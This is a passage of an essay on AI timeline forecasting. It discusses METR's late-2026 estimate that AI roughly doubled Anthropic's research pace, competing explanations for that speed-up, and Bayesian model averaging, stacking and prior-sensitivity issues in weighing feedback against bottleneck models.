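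Companies can also choose when to publish. If a company releases a speed-up figure only when it is impressive, readers will see impressive figures whichever model is right, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. Companies can avoid this by fixing the figure's definition and publication date before anyone knows the result.

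## The 2026 estimates of AI speeding up its own development

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research inside a leading company, which Newman doubted outsiders could see. This estimate is the hardest case for the claim that near-term evidence discriminates poorly between rival models. It was far higher than almost anyone had forecast, and the predictions of feedback and bottleneck models should diverge on the speed of AI research well before they diverge on the economy.

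### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small team worked at Anthropic from August to October to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

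The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. A steady rise on this scale corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a faster rise means a shorter doubling time. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

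Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

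METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but thought other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

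Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they also cover the reasons for crediting AI. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

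METR took no payment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The lack of payment and the partial disagreement make a biased assessment less likely, but they cannot replace the missing data.

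### Other explanations for the faster pace

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning training a year later.

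That explanation predicts that the slope changes once and then stays constant, while a feedback model predicts that it keeps increasing. The two are hard to tell apart with only about a year of data since the change, just as a switch to a steeper exponential is hard to distinguish from superexponential growth.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A sudden jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos model, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, also fitted well. dprkay's own guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace. If so, the slope has increased more than once, as a feedback model predicts.

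The estimate of total acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks the released models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but questions how much of it to credit to AI. Research compute, which is used for experiments, is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the cause. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than 50%.

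AI may still have caused the acceleration indirectly, by making the extra computing power worth buying. But money and supply limit a feedback loop that needs more chips at every turn, and that limit is a large part of a bottleneck model.

Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. Training compute also contributes to progress, so software efficiency would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the required labour uplift is the square of that, 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

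Squaring corresponds to an α of 0.5 in Kwa's equation for research output. With an α of 0.25, the required uplift would be the fourth power, or 16 to 81, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Someone who thinks computing power limits research that tightly should doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. Supporters of rival models can disagree about how to interpret the same measurement, as well as about what will happen next.

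An experiment gives some direct evidence that labour uplift is rising. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score. It compared two AI models with each other, so it cannot show whether total uplift is close to 10.

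### How 1.9 became 1.7

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate how much AI alone speeds up progress. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8, or 1.74 if one takes 80% of the logarithm of 2 instead of the extra speed.

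The factor is sensitive to both inputs. It falls to 1.2 with AI's share at 50% and the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.2 would not have surprised him.

Lifland and his co-authors calculate that a factor of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but a simpler calculation puts it slightly behind. If algorithms supply half of progress, as assumed in the scenario, an overall factor of 1.7 means algorithmic progress is 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, the algorithmic speedup rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, and steady growth between those points would reach 2.4 around September 2026.

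Different baselines may explain part of the difference. METR compares the present pace with the past pace, whereas a multiplier for AI's help measures the present pace against what people would now achieve without AI. If the easier ideas have already been found, people without AI would be slower now than they used to be, so the same observed pace would imply a larger multiplier.

### What moved the forecasts

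In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest influence.

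The authors used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
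| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The change came from reweighting and judgement. The team kept the AI Futures Model and its parameter distributions, but discarded the simulated histories that did not match METR's estimate. They then weighed that result against the simpler extrapolations to reach their own forecasts. They considered changes to the parameters and structure that might explain the model's error, but reached no firm conclusions.

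Discarding runs is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule if the model is sound and the measurement is precise, but both conditions are doubtful here. Even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a factor of at least 1.7, so the February date comes from a few unusual runs.

The measurement is also uncertain, and matching model runs to exactly 1.7 ignores that. For example, suppose a hypothetical forecaster's median for the factor was 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and that the estimate of 1.7 is typically off by about a quarter. If both uncertainties are normal on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster should now expect a factor of about 1.4. Moving to 1.7 would mean abandoning the earlier forecast. That may be reasonable, but it would leave less reason to trust the model's predictions of what happens next.

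The agreement among the methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data, including its index, its employees' reports and its chart of automation. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees overestimate their speed, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. When the team also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the filtered model's dates moved later, because its runs that reached 1.7 by November had typically been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 would require.

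### Google DeepMind's contrary report

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

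Both findings can be true, because the companies use different indices and AI tools, and one may be some months ahead of the other. Still, a steady pace at Google DeepMind is somewhat more likely if Anthropic's acceleration came from a gain specific to Anthropic than if it came from a general feedback loop. If the chance of a steady pace were 75% under the first explanation and 50% under the second, the report would favour the first by 1.5 to 1.

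Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing progress made after the period the October report covered. AI could also contribute a great deal without making the index rise faster, if research is getting harder and progress would otherwise have slowed. His remark is weak evidence either way because it came in an interview and included no figure, whereas the October report described a measured trend.

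### What the bottleneck side has said

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have published a direct reply to METR's estimate by early December 2026. Their earlier writing contains much of their likely reply, though some parts of it are more awkward for their position than others.

AI as Normal Technology mainly argues that the limits lie outside the AI, so its 2025 guide said that recursive self-improvement was not a crux. On that argument, AI research could double in speed without much effect on its economic forecast. But the guide also said that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's finding makes that second claim harder to defend, even though people still do essential parts of the work.

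In September 2026, before METR's estimate existed, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of automation. He compared AI research with software engineering, where many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams had since reached that point but were releasing software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remained unclear. He expected people to remain a bottleneck because they would do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks.

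Narayanan also described a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists produce more while science advances more slowly. AI might worsen this if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas, though he thought it was too early to tell whether AI companies would have this problem. If METR is right, Anthropic has so far avoided it, at least on tasks that benchmarks can measure. Narayanan could reply that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

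He also distinguished faster progress from recursive self-improvement and from an intelligence explosion. METR's estimate is evidence that Anthropic has achieved faster progress. In his July lecture, Narayanan had said that he took recursive self-improvement seriously but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor had also accepted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so they cannot treat the estimate as wholly irrelevant.

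### A ratio of two small probabilities

The feedback model describes AI speeding up its own development, but so much acceleration so soon had been judged very unlikely even under that model. The acceleration strongly favors the feedback model over the bottleneck model only if it was much less likely still under the bottleneck model, and nobody recorded that probability in advance.

The table uses invented probabilities for three versions of the bottleneck model. Under the feedback model, there is a 3% chance that AI's true factor would reach 1.7 by November 2026. If it did, METR would have an 80% chance of reporting what it reported. The last three columns show the likelihood ratio in favour of the feedback model, each assuming a different chance that METR would report the same thing if the true factor were lower.

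| Bottleneck model's view of early acceleration | Its chance of a factor of 1.7 | No false reports | 1% false reports | 5% false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practically impossible | 0.1% | 30 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Possible but unlikely | 1% | 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| As likely as under feedback, but it will not continue | 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If early acceleration is impossible under the bottleneck model and the measurement is certain, the likelihood ratio is 30. That would move even odds to about 97 to 3 and refute the strong form of the thesis. If the model predicts only that acceleration won't continue, the ratio is 1 however good the measurement is.

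Doubts about the measurement matter so much because the result was unlikely under both models. With a 5% chance of a false report, the result favors the other model by only 1.4 to 1 even over the version that rules out acceleration, which moves even odds to about 59 to 41. Given the redactions and the range of alternative estimates, 5% does not seem too high. Better access to the evidence could raise the ratio a great deal even if AI did not change further.

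Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument places them near the bottom row, but their remark that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement places them higher up. Someone who believes that computing power for experiments tightly limits research should be nearer the top. Supporters of a bottleneck model could also move down the table after the fact, as modellers do when they adjust a secondary assumption. This result would then no longer count against them, but they would have to give up the claim that AI cannot speed up AI research much.

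METR's estimate is more useful for choosing among feedback models than for choosing between the two families. Suppose a faster feedback model had given a 30% chance of a factor of 1.7. The estimate would shift the odds toward it, and away from the model that gave 3%, by 10 to 1 if the measurement were certain, and by nearly 4 to 1 if there were a 5% chance of a false report. This helps explain why people who already believed in feedback shortened their forecasts so much. The estimate did not settle the wider dispute, and Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed widely when they debated a few weeks later.

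Whether the acceleration continues should be more informative. If the AI-driven factor really did rise from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, the extra speed (the part above 1) grew 3.5-fold in six months. Another 3.5-fold increase would bring the factor to about 3.5 in May 2027, whereas after a one-off gain it would still be 1.7. With a typical error of 25%, a measurement in May 2027 would provide about 4 nats of expected evidence, a likelihood ratio of 55. But if the factor was only 1.4 in November, the same reasoning predicts 1.8 in May if the acceleration continues and 1.4 if it doesn't, and the expected evidence falls to half a nat, a likelihood ratio of 1.7.

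## Reweighting rival models as data arrive

A forecaster who cannot decide between a feedback model and a bottleneck model can use both through Bayesian model averaging. This method averages the models' forecasts, weighting each by the probability that its model is right, and updates the weights as data arrive. It therefore shows how far a modest likelihood ratio should move a forecast for the 2030s.

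### From weights to a combined forecast

In an invented example, a forecaster gives the feedback and bottleneck structures equal weight. The chance of transformative AI by 2035 is 80% under the feedback structure and 10% under the bottleneck structure, so the combined forecast is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%. If new data are then 1.5 times as likely under the feedback structure as under the bottleneck structure, the weights become 60% and 40%, and the combined forecast rises to 52%.

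To get that ratio of 1.5, the forecaster needs one probability for the data from each structure. But a structure has adjustable parameters, and each setting gives the data a different probability. The solution, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) set out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, is to average over the settings:

marginal likelihood = sum over settings of P(setting) × P(data given setting)

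new weight = prior weight × marginal likelihood / total of these products over all structures

In the table, the bottleneck structure has four equally likely settings for the current pace of progress, and the feedback structure has two for the strength of the feedback.

| Structure and setting | Chance it gave to the data | Its forecast for 2035 | Probability within the structure, before and after |
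|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, very fast pace | 40% | 22% | 25%, 67% |
| Bottleneck, fast pace | 16% | 12% | 25%, 27% |
| Bottleneck, medium pace | 3% | 4% | 25%, 5% |
| Bottleneck, slow pace | 1% | 2% | 25%, 2% |
| Feedback, moderate | 15% | 70% | 50%, 33% |
| Feedback, strong | 30% | 90% | 50%, 67% |

The marginal likelihoods are 15% for the bottleneck structure and 22.5% for the feedback structure, which gives the ratio of 1.5. The bottleneck structure has the best single fit, at 40%, but still loses weight because three of its four settings fitted worse than the strong-feedback setting and the right setting was not specified in advance.

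The last column also includes the effect of updating the settings within each structure. The data support some settings more than others, which raises the bottleneck structure's forecast from 10% to 18% and the feedback structure's from 80% to 83%. With the 60:40 weights, the combined forecast is 57%. About seven points of the 12-point rise from 45% come from reweighting the structures, and five come from updating the settings.

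Forecast dates often depend more on a model's settings than on its assumptions about feedback. If a milestone is eight doublings away, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 brings it forward from 56 months to 29, even if those assumptions stay the same. The AI Futures Project made this kind of change in April 2026, which moved its forecasts for an Automated Coder by about a year and a half.

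### How much the starting weights matter

A likelihood ratio of 2 takes a believer who was 90% sure of the feedback structure to about 95%, and a sceptic who was 10% sure to about 18%. If the forecasts of transformative AI by 2035 remain 80% with the feedback structure and 10% without it, the believer's overall probability rises from 73% to 76%, and the sceptic's rises from 17% to 23%. The same data therefore narrow the gap between them only from 56 to 54 percentage points.

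The believer's odds were 81 times the sceptic's at the start. Any likelihood ratio they both accept multiplies both sets of odds equally, so the factor of 81 never changes. The difference stops mattering once the evidence is overwhelming, since a ratio of 1,000 would leave both more than 99% sure. But the sceptic would need a ratio of 81, or more than six bits of evidence, to reach the believer's starting odds.

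Kokotajlo and Lifland have also stayed about two years apart, even though they use the same model and work on it together. Their median dates for an Automated Coder were a little over two years apart at the start of 2026, two years apart in April, and a little over two years apart in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave them as November 2027 and January 2030. Each batch of news moved both forecasts in the same direction by similar amounts. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog asked whether the two men were mostly failing to persuade each other, and doubted that studying the model would change an outsider's mind if it had not brought its makers closer to agreement. That criticism is too harsh, because shared evidence can be informative without removing a difference in starting points.

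### Sixty-four years without AGI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the whole procedure to a real forecast. Davidson considered what someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field uses, and that AGI has not arrived, but nothing about what AI can do. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

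He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After N failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(N + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, that is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year. He replaced the 50% with an adjustable first-trial probability, 1/γ. In his preferred form, the chance in the next year after n failures is

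1 / (γ + n)

He considered first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100 reasonable. A forecaster unsure which to use can give weight to several rules and reweight them by how well each predicted the absence of AGI. Davidson worked through the case of equal weights on the two ends of the range:

| | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in 1956 | 50% | 50% |
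| Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | 61% | 94% |
| Weight in 2020 | 39% | 61% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 8.9% | 1.5% |

The combined forecast is 4.4%, compared with 5.2% under the original equal weights. The likelihood ratio is 94% divided by 61%, or 1.55, so 64 years without AGI provided less than two-thirds of a bit of evidence for distinguishing between rules that differ tenfold in their initial optimism.

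Updating within each rule lowered the forecast more than reweighting the rules did. In 1956, the two rules together gave a 7.7% chance of AGI within the first 16 years. After 64 failures, updating within each rule had lowered the chance for a 16-year period to 5.2%, and reweighting lowered it by another 0.8 percentage points.

The absence of AGI so far is stronger evidence against models that gave it a higher probability at the outset. When Davidson combined a first-trial probability of 1/20 with a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible, the weight on impossibility grew to 52% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 was 7.7% instead of 16%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on impossibility rose only from 20% to 23%. He concluded that failure so far is a reason to doubt very short timelines but cannot justify a forecast much below 5%. Anyone with a lower forecast must have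 expected before the research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

His full forecast also mixed different definitions of a trial. His central version gave 30% of the initial weight each to definitions based on calendar years, researchers' work and growth in computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He set these weights by intuition. This version gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and versions he regarded as quite extreme gave 1% and 18%.

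Davidson calculated in advance that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025. Much of that fall comes from having fewer years left, not from learning. Under a calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast drops from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because 11 years remain instead of 16. Davidson deliberately left out AI's achievements to provide a starting point that people could adjust for such evidence, so 4.6% is not a sensible forecast for someone who has watched AI since 2021.

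### Three methods in one forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecast of August 2026 is a more recent mixture. The project's model projects how fast effective compute will grow, but it also needs to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. AI Futures Project estimated that requirement in three ways:

- The uplift method finds the level at which AI's help with coding, growing at its present rate, would amount to full automation.
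- The revenue method uses the fact that annualised revenue at the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses what revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, and reads off the matching capability.
- The time-horizon method extends METR's trend to the length of task that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder must handle.

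Each of the three authors then weighted the methods. They gave uplift the most weight, for the same reasons they preferred it as an indicator, and considered revenue a less direct sign of coding ability than time horizon. According to a reader who quoted the model's website, Kokotajlo's forecast put a weight of 49.9% on uplift.

These are sensible reasons, but the weights are not marginal likelihoods. The authors set each method's parameters using recent data, so they had no predictions to score against those data. They could start scoring the methods by recording each one's prediction for the next quarter. Even then, reweighting would provide little evidence about feedback and bottlenecks, because all three methods feed into the same feedback model.

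#### Fitting the runs to a judgement

Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's output was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted the simulation runs to match his own view and used them to forecast when AI would outperform top experts at almost everything. As a simplified example, if 70% of runs reach the Automated Coder by 2030 but the forecaster thinks the probability is 60%, each of those runs counts as 0.86 of a run (60/70) and each of the others counts as 1.33 runs (40/30).

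This keeps the forecasts for different milestones consistent. The arithmetic resembles Bayesian reweighting, but the new weights come from the forecaster's opinion. In November, by contrast, the team filtered its runs to match METR's estimate. A reader who sees only the reweighted output cannot tell whether it reflects the forecaster's opinion or a match to METR's estimate.

Opinions of this kind have an uneven record. An earlier model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, and Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August he was glad he had done so, and he moved his new forecast later for the same reason, though by less. Three months later he and his co-authors expected AI to replace human researchers, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

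#### How independent the methods are

Kokotajlo was more confident because the three methods had agreed "independently". But agreement does not make a weighted mixture narrower than its components. If three methods give the same median and each is uncertain by two years, the mixture is also uncertain by two years, because using a mixture means assuming that only one of them is right. The extra confidence comes from treating the methods as separate measurements of the same date. If their errors were independent, averaging them would cut the uncertainty from two years to 1.2.

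The three methods' errors cannot be fully independent, because all three use the same projections of computing power and staff, which according to Halstead nobody had updated since the previous December. If computing power grows faster than projected, all three dates are too late. The methods also share one person's guesses and the model's account of how automation speeds up progress. If, for illustration, their errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging them cuts the uncertainty only from two years to 1.8, and the three together are as informative as 1.25 independent methods.

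Revenue probably adds the most independent information because it depends on much besides capability, but that also makes it the least reliable of the three. One of the blog's readers pointed out that revenue can keep rising because of adoption and financing terms while capability stays the same.

Kokotajlo also compared the result with a fourth method, which assumed that events would continue at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*. This method gave mid-2027, and he moved his forecast earlier by a month. But he and his colleagues had estimated that speed partly from uplift, revenue and time horizons, so the fourth method reused much of the same evidence.

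### The cost of vague parameters

Unlike simple refitting, marginal likelihoods correct for a structure's flexibility, but they depend heavily on how wide a range of parameter values each modeller allows. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) compares a model in which a quantity is exactly zero with a flexible one in which it has a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s. Suppose a single measurement, with a standard error of 1, comes out at 3. If s is 3, the measurement favours the flexible model by 18 to 1. If s is 1,000, it favours the zero model by 11 to 1, because the flexible model spreads its probability over thousands of units and puts little of it near 3.

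In the limit of an infinitely wide range, the simpler model wins whatever the data are. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) calls this Bartlett's paradox, after a 1957 paper by the statistician Maurice Bartlett, and notes that others call it the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

The paradox affects the earlier comparison between constant doubling times (model A) and shrinking ones (model B). With six periods of data and an error of one doubling, the typical ratio in favour of B was 205 when A's rate was fixed at its original value. In the next table, A's rate can vary around one doubling per period, but A's starting level is fixed. B is true and has no free parameters.

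| Spread allowed in A's rate, in doublings per period | Expected evidence for B, in nats | Typical ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 205 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 7 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 122 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 1,200 |

A little flexibility helps A because it lets A follow B's curve more closely. Beyond that, A loses weight because its prior puts more probability on absurd rates. Widening the prior's spread from 10 to 100 raises the ratio against A tenfold, although A's closest fit to the data hardly changes. Yao and colleagues describe the same effect for a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. A prior with a spread of 10 is already almost flat over that range, but widening it to 100 or 1,000 divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

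A modeller who chooses a huge range to seem open-minded can therefore make a structure score badly by accident. Someone who understands the arithmetic could do the same to a rival's structure on purpose. The best protection is for supporters of each structure to set its ranges before the data arrive, using values they expect, and for whoever compares the structures to report results for several widths. Statisticians have also proposed technical fixes, including raising the prior weight of the vaguer hypothesis to offset the width of its range.

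*Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) recommends mostly neglecting ratios close to 1, partly because they are so sensitive to these choices. A forecaster who followed this advice strictly would leave the weights unchanged after almost every near-term observation about AI. The advice makes sense for a single ratio of 1.5 that an equally reasonable range would turn into 0.8. But ten independent, well-founded ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58, and a forecaster who discarded each one would miss their combined effect.

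A vague prior on a parameter doesn't lower a model's marginal likelihood if the parameter has no effect on the data so far. For example, current measurements of METR's time horizon have practically the same probability whether a modeller allows ceilings up to ten thousand hours or ten million. Comparing marginal likelihoods can therefore test guesses about the current growth rate, but not guesses about the distant ceilings on which the long-run forecast depends.

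### When every listed model is wrong

Model averaging assumes that one of the listed structures is true. If none is, more data will still push almost all the weight onto the structure whose predictions come closest to the truth. Yao and his co-authors illustrate this with measurements that have a true average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The candidate models say that the average is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. With enough data, almost all the weight goes to 3, even though that model is false. After 200 measurements, the typical odds for 3 over 4 are hundreds of millions to one, but in about 8% of cases random variation makes 4 the favourite instead.

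For AI, the truth might be that feedback is real but chip supply stops it after a few doublings. One way to allow for this is to reserve some weight for an unlisted structure. Suppose the feedback and bottleneck structures start at 45% each and "something else" at 10%. A result then arrives that had a probability of 3% under feedback, 1% under the bottleneck and perhaps 20% under a vague alternative. The weights become 36%, 12% and 53%. The feedback structure loses weight even though the result was three times as likely under it as under the bottleneck structure. The 20% is a guess, and nobody knows what the unlisted structure predicts for 2035, but the calculation does show that both known models did badly. METR's November estimate was roughly this kind of result, because it surprised feedback modellers too.

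Duplicates distort the weights too. If researchers have published six variants of the feedback model and one bottleneck model, weighting all seven equally gives the feedback family 86% of the total before any data arrive. It is better to divide the weight between the families first and then among the variants in each.

#### Stacking

Yao and his co-authors recommend a different way of setting weights, called stacking. The forecaster leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for every observation in turn, the forecaster chooses the weights whose mixture predicted the missing observations best. With p_k(i) as the probability that model k gave to observation i, the weights w maximise

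the average over i of log(w₁ × p₁(i) + w₂ × p₂(i) + …)

The resulting weights describe a useful mixture, not which model is true. Adding copies of a model leaves the mixture unchanged. Very wide parameter ranges matter much less than they do under marginal likelihood, because each model has already been fitted to the other observations. In one simulation where a listed model was true, stacking identified it with enough data, while weights based on marginal likelihood did not, because the priors were vague.

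Stacking has three weaknesses for long-range AI forecasts. The first is that it needs a lot of data. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. By that standard, the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, would need 165 observations. METR's original trend included 12 AI models.

Leaving out one point from a trend mostly tests whether a model can fill a gap. A curve fitted to data from 2023 and 2025 will predict 2024 well even if it is useless for 2027. Testers can avoid this by predicting each observation only from earlier ones.

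The third problem remains even then, because stacking sets weights by accuracy over only the range the data cover. Suppose that in each of eight quarters the feedback structure gave the observed result a 30% chance and the bottleneck structure gave it 31%. Stacking would put all the weight on the bottleneck structure, and the forecast of transformative AI by 2035 would fall from 45% to 10%. Bayesian averaging would multiply eight ratios of 31 to 30, which gives 1.3, and lower the forecast only to 40%. If the two structures had predicted equally well in every quarter, all sets of weights would have scored the same, and stacking could have returned any forecast between 10% and 80%. Real data would vary more than this, and a prior on the weights, which the stacking paper suggests for long lists of models, would restrain the result, but adding such a prior again relies on the forecaster's judgement.

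Neither method can add a kind of world that is missing from the list. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats a concession by Yao and his co-authors that a weighted mixture cannot reproduce a truth in which several causes act together. Mixing a fast future with a slow one does not produce a future in which feedback and bottlenecks both operate and transformative AI arrives in between. Where possible, Yao and his co-authors would build one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases. In Kwa's equation for research output, for example, α could range from values at which computing power tightly limits research to values at which it hardly does. Choosing between structures would then mean estimating α, though people could still disagree about its range.

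### Why a median can mislead

A mixture of fast and slow structures often has two peaks, and its median may fall in a period to which neither structure assigns much probability. To extend the example, suppose the feedback structure spreads its probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2027, which puts 80% before 2035. Suppose the bottleneck structure puts 10% before 2035, none in the next ten years, and the remaining 90% evenly from 2045 to 2090.

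| Evidence, starting from equal weights | Weight on feedback | Chance by 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 for feedback | 60% | 52% | 2034 |
| None | 50% | 45% | 2036 |
| 1.25 to 1 for the bottleneck | 44% | 41% | Anywhere from 2037 to 2045 |
| 1.5 to 1 for the bottleneck | 40% | 38% | 2048 |

Evidence that favours one structure over the other by 1.5 to 1 moves the chance by 2035 up or down by seven percentage points. The median moves a little over a year earlier if the evidence favours feedback, and about twelve years later if it favours the bottleneck. Reporting only the medians would make the second case look like a dramatic change of mind. In the third row, the median falls in a period that both structures rule out.

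Forecasters with similar medians can also disagree about the slow tail. In August 2026, Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029 and Lifland's was a year later. But Halstead was 90% sure it would arrive by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070, if nobody deliberately slowed development. A government planning pensions would have to account for that difference, though a company planning for the next five years could treat the two forecasts as nearly the same.

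A more useful report gives the weight on each model structure, each structure's own forecast, and the combined probability for several dates. It also explains that forecasts may become less certain as data arrive. When a reader asked whether another year of results would narrow the forecast range for an Automated Coder, a modeller at AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should fall on average but "could easily go up". Slower progress than expected would move more of the probability into the long tail, where computing power and staff grow more slowly and each further step takes more years.
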